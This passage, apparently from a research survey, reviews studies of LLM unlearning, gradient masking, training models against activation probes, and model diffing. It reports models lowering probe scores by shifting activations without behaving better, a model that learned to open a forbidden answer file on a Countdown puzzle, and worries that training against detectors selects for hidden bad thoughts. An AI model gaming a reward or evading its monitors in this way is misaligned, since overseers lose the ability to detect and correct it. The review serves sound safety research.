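The two papers are compatible. Guo and colleagues also found that edits in different places did about equally well on the wording used in training, but the results differed when they changed the format or retrained the model. The location of an edit may have little effect on whether an answer changes, but more on how much of the old knowledge survives.

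### What unlearning changes in a language model

More recently, researchers have studied how unlearning moves activations and which of those movements retraining reverses. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded MLP activations on the text to be forgotten and computed their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

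Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations in the original model, after unlearning, and after retraining on T. The share of the change along component $v_k$ that retraining reverses is

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

If unlearning lowers the activation along component $v_k$ from 10 to 2 and retraining raises it to 9, the recovery is 7/8. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and that retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Recovery was much lower along minor components, but unlearning had barely changed those, so their recovery ratios have small denominators and are noisy.

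A simplified analysis, which treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, predicts this pattern. After $T_r$ retraining steps,

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed only 3% along the minor one. The dominant components are shared by many examples, so retraining on T restores them for V as well.

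To test this, Xiao and colleagues removed the average activation and the largest components before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acted on the minor ones. They added this step to MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs towards being perpendicular to the original outputs, much as circuit-breaker training does with the residual stream. They also combined it with an earlier method that filters dominant components out of the gradients. The table shows accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%.

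| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With the minor-component loss | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With gradient filtering | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Gradient filtering accounted for most of the effect, and the new loss helped only a little without it. The choice of components to remove also mattered. Removing 32 middling components instead gave 36.9% accuracy after retraining, and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%, both about the same as with filtering alone.

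An accuracy of 31.6% is not far above guessing, but the knowledge could still be in the model, blocked in a way that is harder to undo. The formula predicts slow recovery along minor components, not removal of the knowledge. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the gradients along these components average out across examples, so longer retraining might not reverse the change either.

The same pattern suggests that an old probe that reads mainly dominant components would lose its signal during ordinary unlearning and should regain much of it when the answers return, though nobody seems to have tested this.

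### Image classifiers and the comparison with retraining

Three other papers from 2026 used image classifiers, which are small enough for researchers to retrain from scratch without the deleted data. The retrained models provide the baseline missing from tests of relearning speed. It is uncertain how far the results apply to language models.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used unlearning methods to remove a class of images from ResNet-18 and compared the results with ten models trained without that class. They fine-tuned each model on five images of the class and counted the epochs until accuracy on it reached 90%. Seven of the ten models trained without the class reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. Models unlearned with a method called SSD took 25 to 35 epochs. Those unlearned with another method, POUR-D, took 15 or 16 epochs in two of three runs and did not reach 90%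 in the third. Both methods had lowered accuracy on the class to about zero before fine-tuning, so the faster recovery suggests that some information about the class remained.

Relearning speed alone can be misleading, even with this baseline. After unlearning with a third method, SCRUB, accuracy on the forgotten class recovered in 4 or 5 epochs, but accuracy on all other classes was zero by then. A model that assigns every image to the forgotten class would produce the same result.

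Yong and colleagues also found that, for several methods, the unlearned models differed from retrained ones more along the direction in which retraining moves the average activation for the forgotten class than along other directions. They interpret this as a structured remainder, but a mismatch isn't necessarily leftover knowledge. One method, Amnesiac, produced representations of the class with a similarity of only 0.087 to those of a retrained model, compared with 0.800 between retrained models. The Amnesiac model never relearned the class within the test, so unlearning may simply have damaged its representations.

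*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether carefully selecting which weights to update leaves less knowledge of the forgotten class in the model. It compared SalUn, which updates only the weights with the largest gradients on that class (here the top half), with updating a random half and updating all the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero in all three cases.

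They then averaged the late-layer features of five images from the class and classified other images by how close their features were to such averages. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this method identified 93.2% of the forgotten class's images after SalUn, 93.9% when the weights to change were chosen at random and 93.6% with no selection, compared with 41.5% for a retrained model. The choice of weights made little difference, as in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic runs, where mapped and random components tied.

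Habbati and colleagues attribute the tie to the gradients. Before any selection, about 92% of the squared gradient was already in the later part of the network, so each selection acted in much the same place. But the model could stop naming the forgotten class without late updates. When the researchers froze the last block and the output layer and trained only earlier layers, accuracy on that class still dropped to between 0% and 4%.

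A linear probe could still find the unlearned class wherever the update was placed. On CIFAR-10, it identified 96.8% of the class's images after early updates and 98.0% after SalUn. But it also identified 91.8% in a retrained model that had never seen the class, so most of the probe's success came from general visual features, and only 5 or 6 points suggest remaining knowledge. On CIFAR-100, late updates lowered the closeness score to that of a retrained model, so a developer who used only that score would have concluded that the class was gone, yet the linear probe still did about 5 points better than on a retrained model.

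Retraining can also teach a model something that the original never learned. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove this with a small example. One feature, a shortcut, predicts the label in all the data. A second feature predicts the label in the data to be kept but the opposite label in the data to be deleted. The researchers scale the two groups so that the second feature's effects cancel, and the original model ignores it. A model retrained after the deletion, even of a tiny group, relies on that feature instead of the shortcut.

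Unlearning by training on random labels doesn't make this switch. If the deleted share is $\varepsilon$, the strength of the shortcut relative to the useful feature settles at

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}$$

which is 49.5 for a deletion of 1%. Under retraining, the ratio goes to zero. A map of the original model would not contain the feature that a clean model uses.

In their main experiments, Dolgova and colleagues deleted 20% of CIFAR-100 and applied eight unlearning methods to a small vision transformer. None closely matched the features of retrained models on the deleted images. Some methods left the original features largely intact, while others changed them a great deal without bringing them closer to those of the retrained models.

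Two models can give the same output while differing internally, and the difference can stay hidden until training resumes. Suppose each model scores an image by multiplying a feature by an output weight, and both give a score of 2. The first has a feature of 2 and a weight of 1, and the second has a feature of 1 and a weight of 2. A training step changes each output weight in proportion to its feature. If it adds 0.2 to the first model's weight and 0.1 to the second's, the scores become 2.4 and 2.1.

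Dolgova and colleagues tested this by freezing each model's features and training a new output layer on the retained images and half of the deleted ones. The further a model's features were from those of retrained models, the more its accuracy on the deleted images usually differed from that of the retrained models. The original model and the model produced by one method that had barely changed it formed a separate group. Adding the missing features and removing the surplus ones brought the models' behaviour closer to that of retrained models, which is better evidence than the correlation. Because the deleted images used in training and testing came from the same classes, recovered accuracy alone would not show that information had remained, so the comparison with retrained models is needed to interpret the result.

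### Confining knowledge while a model learns it

All these methods start with a model whose knowledge is already wherever ordinary training put it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing the location in advance. Their method masks gradients according to the training example, so that text on a chosen topic updates only a chosen part of the network. Developers can delete that part after training.

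Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed gradients for the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words. They call this absorption, and it matters because labels are rarely complete. In a small model trained on children's stories, they routed gradients from stories about forests to extra neurons and then deleted the neurons. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, this removed the topic better than every method they compared it with, including training without the labelled stories.

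Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted topic, and treat each training example according to its label:

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights the text can update |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
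| Labelled as other text | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

On text about the unwanted topic, the algorithm computes every gradient, then sets those for the unreserved weights to zero before the update. Cloud and colleagues had masked gradients at the activations instead, which still let some unreserved weights learn from the unwanted text. On other text, the algorithm sets the reserved weights to zero, which trains the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

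The two-weight model shows why masking concentrates a fact. Let $f$ be the reserved weight and $r$ the other, both starting at 0. Each example of the fact raises every unmasked weight by the same amount, until $r + f = 1$. Ordinary training brings both to 0.5. If the mask protects $r$ on every example, $f$ reaches 1 and $r$ stays at 0, so deleting $f$ removes the fact completely.

If one example in ten is unlabelled and updates both weights, $r$ grows a tenth as fast as $f$, so $r$ ends at about 0.09 and $f$ at about 0.91. Once $f$ encodes the fact, the model makes no error on the unlabelled examples, so they no longer change $r$. If the developer had instead trained only on the unlabelled examples, the model could have learned the whole fact from them.

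When unlearning starts on a finished model, both weights already hold the fact. The unlearning loss depends on the output or on activations, so it can reach its target while $r$ still holds part of the fact. Cloud and colleagues suggest that methods which try to find and prune the right part after training do poorly because that part is so hard to find. Masking avoids the search by preventing the fact from forming outside a chosen part.

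Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. They then fine-tuned it on biology until its loss matched that of a model trained normally:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Training without biology articles | 85 million |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
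| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Retraining on the forgotten subject can teach it afresh, so the masked model's result has to be compared with a baseline, which the filtered models provide. The masked model relearned the subject no faster than they did. The RMU model needed about a seventh as much text, which suggests that RMU had left much of the knowledge in place. Masking also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, measured in computation.

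To measure leakage, the researchers trained smaller models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove their Spanish ability. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled and estimated how much Spanish ability the unreserved weights gained from them. Leakage fell consistently as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, as expected from absorption. But the largest model is less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3 8B, so the trend may not continue. On the English stories, masking did somewhat worse than filtering.

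*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The aim is to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

Masking is attractive for monitoring because the developer knows where the knowledge is without having to search for it. This holds only while the mask is in use. If someone later fine-tunes the model on biology without the mask, any weight can learn the subject, and a probe on the reserved heads and neurons could miss whatever the model has relearned elsewhere.

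## Training a model against a probe that reads it

Circuit breaking and INSEP can disable an old probe as a side effect. Some researchers train against a probe directly, by putting its score into the training objective. They do this because a probe may detect a problem that isn't visible in the finished answer, such as a lie. The risk is that the model can lower the score by changing the activations that the probe reads, without behaving any better.

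### The hinge loss and three kinds of probe

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained models to be harmless using probes as the only training signal. They started with Mistral 7B Instruct, which has almost no safety training, and a copy of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed. Both models comply with most harmful requests. They fitted a linear probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, so that its score, $z(h) = w \cdot h + b$, is positive on harmful text.

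At each training step, the model writes answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scores every token. The loss for a token with activation $h$ is

$$\max(0,\ 1 + z(h))$$

A token that scores 2 has a loss of 3, one that scores −0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and one that scores −1 or less has no loss. This is a hinge loss. Its slope is zero below −1, so training stops lowering a token's score once the token scores as safe by a margin of 1. A second term penalises changes to the model's token probabilities on ordinary instructions, which protects its other abilities.

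The loss depends on the activations, so the model can reduce it without changing what it writes. Suppose harmful tokens score 2, harmless ones score −2, and training shifts every activation so that all scores drop by 3. The scores are now −1 and −5, and the loss is zero. If the later layers still work despite the shift, the answers may be as harmful as before.

Libon and colleagues compared three ways of handling the probe. A frozen probe keeps its original weights. A continuously updated probe is trained a little further after each change to the model, on the model's new activations for the same labelled answers. A retrained probe is trained from scratch each time. A uniform shift doesn't work against the last two. In the example, a probe refitted to scores of −1 and −5 would put its boundary at −3, so harmful tokens would again score 2 above it.

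They ran each method with a single linear probe and with a set of 16 nonlinear probes, which flags a token as harmful if any probe in the set does. The table gives harmfulness on 40 direct requests, scored from 0 to 1 by a judge model.

| Probe used in training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Linear, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
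| Linear, retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 nonlinear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 nonlinear, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 nonlinear, retrained | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the loss reached zero while harmfulness on a separate set of 100 requests stayed above 0.40 in every run. The activations moved much as in the example, with scores for harmful and harmless answers falling together until the harmful average crossed the fixed boundary, but the two groups remained separate. The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed.

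The selected models trained with continuously updated probes became less harmful, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their answers. When asked how to make a bomb, one of these models gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text, as also happens after circuit breaking. The probe loss penalises harmful activations but gives the model no examples of good replies.

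The results for honesty were clearer. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against continuously updated dishonesty probes, fitted on examples of models instructed to lie or tell the truth. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's belief and then pressures it to say the opposite. The share of answers consistent with the model's stated belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes, 0.70 with sets of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with sets of linear probes. General ability did not fall, and the answers stayed coherent. Before training, a probe fitted on instructed lies had an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK, so training against the probe reduced a kind of dishonesty that the probe detected rather poorly.

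### What survives the training

After training models against continuously updated probes, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes, which still detected harmfulness and dishonesty. For harmfulness, their AUROCs were 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two starting models. For dishonesty, they were 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes also worked after training against a frozen probe, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness.

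These figures use the best layer in each model, so they test whether the concept is readable at any layer (L4) rather than at the original one (L2). Measurements at every layer support the stronger conclusion (L2) for most of the network, although some later layers became harder to read when the probe had been retrained at each step. The main test also used answers from a dataset, so it shows that the trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text when it processes someone else's writing, but not whether a new probe would catch the harmful answers the model still writes.

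The training also protected the models against removal of the refusal direction. Removing it changed harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07 in the four models trained with continuously updated probes, but raised it from 0.09 to 0.76 in the standard Llama 3 8B. The probe-trained models hardly ever refused, so there was little refusal to remove, and the result probably doesn't mean that refusal had spread over many directions. The protection was less reliable with retrained probes, where harmfulness rose by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four models.

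Ordinary fine-tuning undid the probe training almost completely. When Libon and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained with updated nonlinear probes, but only from 0.11 to 0.12 in the standard Llama 3 8B. Possibly the probe training had made only a small update to a harmful model, but they did not test this. They also did not rerun the probes after this fine-tuning, so we don't know whether the activations reverted too.

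### A score as a reward, and a score with gradients

Libon and colleagues pass gradients through the probe: they calculate how each weight affects the score and change the weights to lower it. The alternative is to treat the score as a plain number and subtract it from a reward. Fel and colleagues show how the two differ. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes answer $y$, and $g(y)$ the probe's score on the activations for that answer. The average score is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,g(y)$. Both factors depend on the model's weights, so by the product rule its gradient has two parts:

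$$\sum_y g(y)\,\nabla\pi(y) \;+\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla g(y)$$

A training update that lowers a model's average probe score can have two parts. The first makes high-scoring answers less likely, and the second lowers the score of an answer the model has already written. Reinforcement learning with the score as a penalty uses only the first part, whereas training with gradients through the probe adds the second.

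Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 60% of the time and a harmless one otherwise, and the probe scores these 2 and −2. The average score is 0.4. Training could bring it down to −1.2 by cutting harmful answers to 20%, or by lowering both scores by 1.6 while the model gives each answer as often as before. The first part of the gradient can only push towards fewer harmful answers, while the second pushes towards lower scores for the same answers.

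Training a model with the probe's score as a reward changes the probe's input, because updates that change the model's answers also change its activations. Researchers can keep this from affecting the score by running each answer through a frozen copy of the original model and probing the copy's activations. The model in training can then lower its score only by writing different text.

### Cheating at Countdown

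Fel and colleagues compared these options on Countdown, a number puzzle in which Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, and a file held the exact answer, but the model was instructed not to open it. The model could also get full marks honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. They trained the model with GRPO, giving a higher reward for solving the puzzle in fewer attempts.

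Without a penalty, the share of attempts in which the model opened the forbidden file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The researchers then subtracted a probe-based score from the reward, set by the highest-scoring token in the attempt. All versions of this penalty suppressed the cheating within about ten updates, and the share of honest solutions reached 0.96 to 0.98. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect. Discarding attempts in which the model opened the file worked in only one run out of three.

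The trained versions affected the original probe differently. Fel and colleagues tested the probe by running the untrained model's attempts through each trained version and measuring balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted ones.

| Probe tested on the trained model | Gradients through the score | Score used only as a reward |
|---|---|---|
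| Original probe, before training | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Original probe, after 150 updates (L1) | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Refitted probe (L2) | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 |

The model had stopped cheating in both cases, so its behaviour didn't show that the original probe's accuracy was close to chance in one of them. However, balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so a uniform shift in the activations could produce a score of 0.57 even if the probe still ranked forbidden actions above permitted ones.

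The change in behaviour carried over to a chess task that the models had not trained on, which included a forbidden solution file. The starting model opened the file in 30% of puzzles, the model trained without a penalty in 99%, and the models trained with one in at most 0.4%. Training with a separate frozen model as the scorer produced the highest rate of honest solutions, 71%.

### The harmfulness runs

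Fel and colleagues next returned to Libon and colleagues' setting, with the same two starting models, and measured AUROC, which a uniform shift does not affect. They compared the hinge loss, with a probe refitted after every update, against a reward based on the difference of means between harmful and harmless answers. They chose the least harmful version from each method that kept 95% of the model's general ability and answered at least 80% of safe requests. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

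| Training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| DPO, with pairs chosen by a judge that reads the text | 0.25 | 92% | 0.86 |
| Hinge loss, gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Difference of means as reward, read from the current model | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Difference of means as reward, read from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

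On Llama, the original probe's score fell to 0.52 with the hinge loss but only to 0.85 with the frozen copy. The reward reduced harm the most, but with it Mistral refused a fifth of safe requests, the maximum the selection rule allowed.

The hinge loss and the reward differ in more than their gradients, but two control experiments by Fel and colleagues help isolate the gradients' effect. In the first, they used the probe from the hinge loss as a reward instead, and the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. In the second, they added the hinge loss to a training run that had left the probe largely intact, and the probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Together, these results are good evidence that the gradients lowered the probe's AUROC, although each setting had only one run.

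The original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe in the loss was fixed or refitted during training. After 400 updates on Mistral it was 0.30, so the original probe's ranking had reversed. The uniform shift that Libon and colleagues saw in the first few steps would have left AUROC unchanged, so longer training must have changed more than that. Moving the monitor to another layer would not have helped much, because the original probes got worse at layers from about 6 upwards.

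After those 400 updates, a new linear probe still had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, and a nonlinear probe scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher. The concept had therefore moved to another linear direction rather than turning into the nonlinear code that repeated deletion produced in Fel and colleagues' small network.

When the probe reads from a frozen copy of the model, changing the trained model's activations no longer increases the reward, so training changes the text instead. This protects the monitor better than it protects the quality of the answers. After long enough training, the models wrote lengthy moralising passages or repeated their refusals, which the probe scored as harmless.

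### How a direction can rotate while the old probe works

In the Mistral run with a frozen copy, the difference of means rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. Under the hinge loss, the difference of means did not rotate much further (up to 62 degrees), but the probe failed.

A linear probe with weights $w$ measures only the part of each activation that lies along $w$. If $d$ is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless text, the mean probe scores differ by $w \cdot d$. Training can add any vector $u$ to $d$ without changing that gap, as long as $w \cdot u = 0$. Under this condition, $u$ can still vary in all but one of the activation space's thousands of dimensions.

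In this example, a layer has two numbers, and a probe reads only the first, with its alarm set at 2. In every row of the table, $d$ is the harmful average minus the harmless average.

| | Harmless average | Harmful average | Rotation of $d$ | Average scores | Harmful average raises the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | — | 0 and 4 | Yes |
| Growth in an unread direction | (0, 0) | (4, 4.8) | 50° | 0 and 4 | Yes |
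| Rotation at constant length | (0, 0) | (2.6, 3.1) | 50° | 0 and 2.6 | Yes, barely |
| Uniform shift | (−3, 0) | (1, 0) | 0° | −3 and 1 | No |

The second and third rows have the same angle, but only the third has a smaller gap. The last row has no rotation and a good ranking, but the monitor flags nothing. The frozen probes in Libon and colleagues' experiment at first failed this way.

A rough calculation suggests that Mistral was closer to the second row than the third. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUROC of 0.87 means that the averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. If the probe had pointed exactly along the old difference between the groups, rotating that difference by 50 degrees without changing its length would have reduced the gap to 1.0 standard deviations and the AUROC to about 0.77. The measured AUROC was 0.84,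 so either much of the movement was in directions that the probe ignores, or the two averages moved further apart. The standard deviations may also have changed, which would affect the AUROC.

### Preference pairs chosen by a probe

A probe can also guide training by selecting the data before any weights change. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 abusive online comments. They scored the replies with a probe on the model's layer 20, then ran DPO with the least toxic reply as the chosen answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. No gradient passed through the probe. For comparison, they also ran DPO on pairs picked by a classifier that reads the text. They then tested other probes that had not been used in training.

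| Pairs picked by | Toxic replies | AUROC of frozen probes not used in training | AUROC of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three methods reduced toxicity from 23%. Surprisingly, the probes remained more effective when a probe had picked the training pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on these pairs favours keeping the features that separate them. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Each condition had one run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so 11% and 14% differ by only three replies. After classifier-based training, the refitted probes did worse than the frozen ones. Refitting shouldn't normally make a probe worse, so this suggests that the measurements are noisy.

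Wehner and Fritz also tested adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, with gradients passing through a frozen probe. The penalty only reduced toxic replies from 38% to 35%. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without the penalty, and refitted probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the model mainly lowered all its probe scores and kept their order, much as in the uniform shift. The probe lost far less accuracy than in Fel and colleagues' runs, perhaps because the penalty had so little effect on the model.

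### The dispute over the "most forbidden technique"

Many people who work on AI safety think that developers should never train on interpretability signals. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who calls such training "the most forbidden technique", and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), who argues that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. Training keeps producing bad behaviours and removes the ones that the detector catches, so the ones it misses accumulate. Several other papers have found that models trained against a detector sometimes learn to evade it instead of losing the bad behaviour.

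The argument sharpened when Goodfire, the company where Fel and colleagues work, made such training part of its plans. Its *Intentional design* (2026) proposes using interpretability to work out what a model would learn from each piece of data, then intervening to change what it learns. Goodfire therefore has a stake in whether the method is safe.

In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defends this research but does not claim that developers should use the method on their most advanced models. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Internals might also help with goals that are hard to specify from outputs, such as good behaviour that does not depend on being watched.

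Nanda thinks the strongest objection is that interpretability should serve as a test set, kept out of training to provide an independent check afterwards. A commenter on the post adds that the burden of proof tends to be misplaced, because companies will use a helpful technique until someone shows that it hides bad behaviour. Nanda replies that interpretability includes many tools, and some may still work when others fail. Nonlinear probes may work after linear ones fail, and probes for one concept may work even if those for another don't.

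Nanda asked whether training against a frozen probe would prevent anyone from fitting a new one later. It did not in Libon and colleagues' runs or in Fel and colleagues'. Nanda also asked how much harder a probe is to break without gradients through it. On Countdown, the original probe's balanced accuracy stayed at 0.87 or above when training did not use those gradients, and fell to 0.57 when it did. A commenter had expected the reverse, that a reward would teach a model to avoid many probes while gradients would disable only one.

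Nanda was more worried about probes that researchers retrain regularly during training, since these pressure the model to become unreadable by any probe. The results so far don't support this worry. New linear probes worked about as well after training with updated probes as after training with frozen ones, and only the updated probes made the models much less harmful. But the runs lasted 30 to 400 updates, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Longer or stronger training could still produce a nonlinear code in a language model, as happened in Fel and colleagues' small network when they recomputed the deleted direction often enough.

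Mowshowitz's warning holds for the most careless version of the method, in which a developer passes gradients through a probe and then keeps the same probe as the monitor. This evidence makes a total ban harder to justify, because a reward read from a frozen copy changed behaviour more than passing gradients through the probe did, and the original probe still worked almost as well as before.

The results are much less informative about a model that hides its aims from its developers, which is the case that worries the critics most. Refitting a probe requires labelled examples, and these are easy to get for harmful text or for opening a forbidden file. But if a model hid its aims well enough to deceive its developers, they would not know which of its answers to label as deceptive. Probes fitted on instructed lies might detect the deception, but their AUROC on MASK was only 0.73, even before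 any training against them.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which a company may train on interpretability signals if it runs its safety evaluations on the version of the model from before that training and keeps that version available. This preserves an independent test, but only of the earlier version, so the test would miss problems that arose during the probe training or any later fine-tuning.

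## Model diffing, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who has kept the earlier version of a model can run the same text through both versions and compare their activations. Researchers call this model diffing. It can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe tests for one concept that a researcher chose in advance. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, liken it to reviewing software by looking at what changed since the last version.

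A monitor relies on measurements of where a behaviour sits in the model, and researchers hope a diff will show which of these need repeating after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning slightly changes nearly every number in an activation vector, so researchers have to describe the change in more meaningful units, and their choice of units limits what they can find.

### Reusing the earlier model's dictionary

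The method that takes the least compute uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the model before fine-tuning. Researchers run both models on the same text and compare how active each of the autoencoder's features is. This makes sense only if those features still describe the fine-tuned model's activations.

*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane et al., 2024) tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model also works on the chat version, by replacing the chat model's middle-layer activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. In Mistral-7B, this raised the chat model's prediction loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. However, the base autoencoder explained only 60.9% of the variation in the chat model's activations, compared with 69.2% for the chat autoencoder. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B and on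 unusually large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of the total, so developers have to check for transfer in each model.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model can describe a change from fine-tuning only as more or less of the features it already has. If fine-tuning created a new direction, the autoencoder would miss it or represent it with the nearest existing features. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by training the autoencoder further on the fine-tuned model and tracking how its features change.

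### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from both models at once. For each piece of text, an encoder reads both models' activations and computes one list of feature strengths, $f_j \ge 0$. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that list:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

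Feature $j$ is therefore active on the same text in both models, but its direction $d_j$ can differ between them in angle and length. Training reduces the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, which is proportional to

$$\sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

Researchers then compare the two lengths:

$$\text{relative length} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

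A value of 0.5 means that the feature's decoder vector is equally long in both models. A value of 1 means that the vector has zero length in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning introduced the feature. A value of 0 means that it has zero length in the fine-tuned model, which suggests that fine-tuning removed the feature.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and most of the rest shared. Nearly all the shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both models, which is encouraging for frozen probes. But for a few thousand, the directions in the two models had a very low or even negative correlation. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, though they did not investigate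 this. A frozen probe for one of these concepts would be at particular risk of failing.

Most of the features specific to one model were hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found that such features tend to activate on a lot of text and respond to several unrelated things.

### Why a strengthened feature can look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the penalty can make a shared feature look specific to the chat model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of the feature's contribution $p$. For a concept of strength $a$, the crosscoder minimises

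$$(a - p)^2 + 0.5\,p$$

The best choice is $p = a - 0.25$, or zero if that is negative. The contribution is 0.75 in the chat model and zero in the base model, so the feature counts as specific to the chat model even though the base model already had the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. It can make a concept that fine-tuning strengthened in place look like one that fine-tuning created.

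The penalty can also split a feature in two. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

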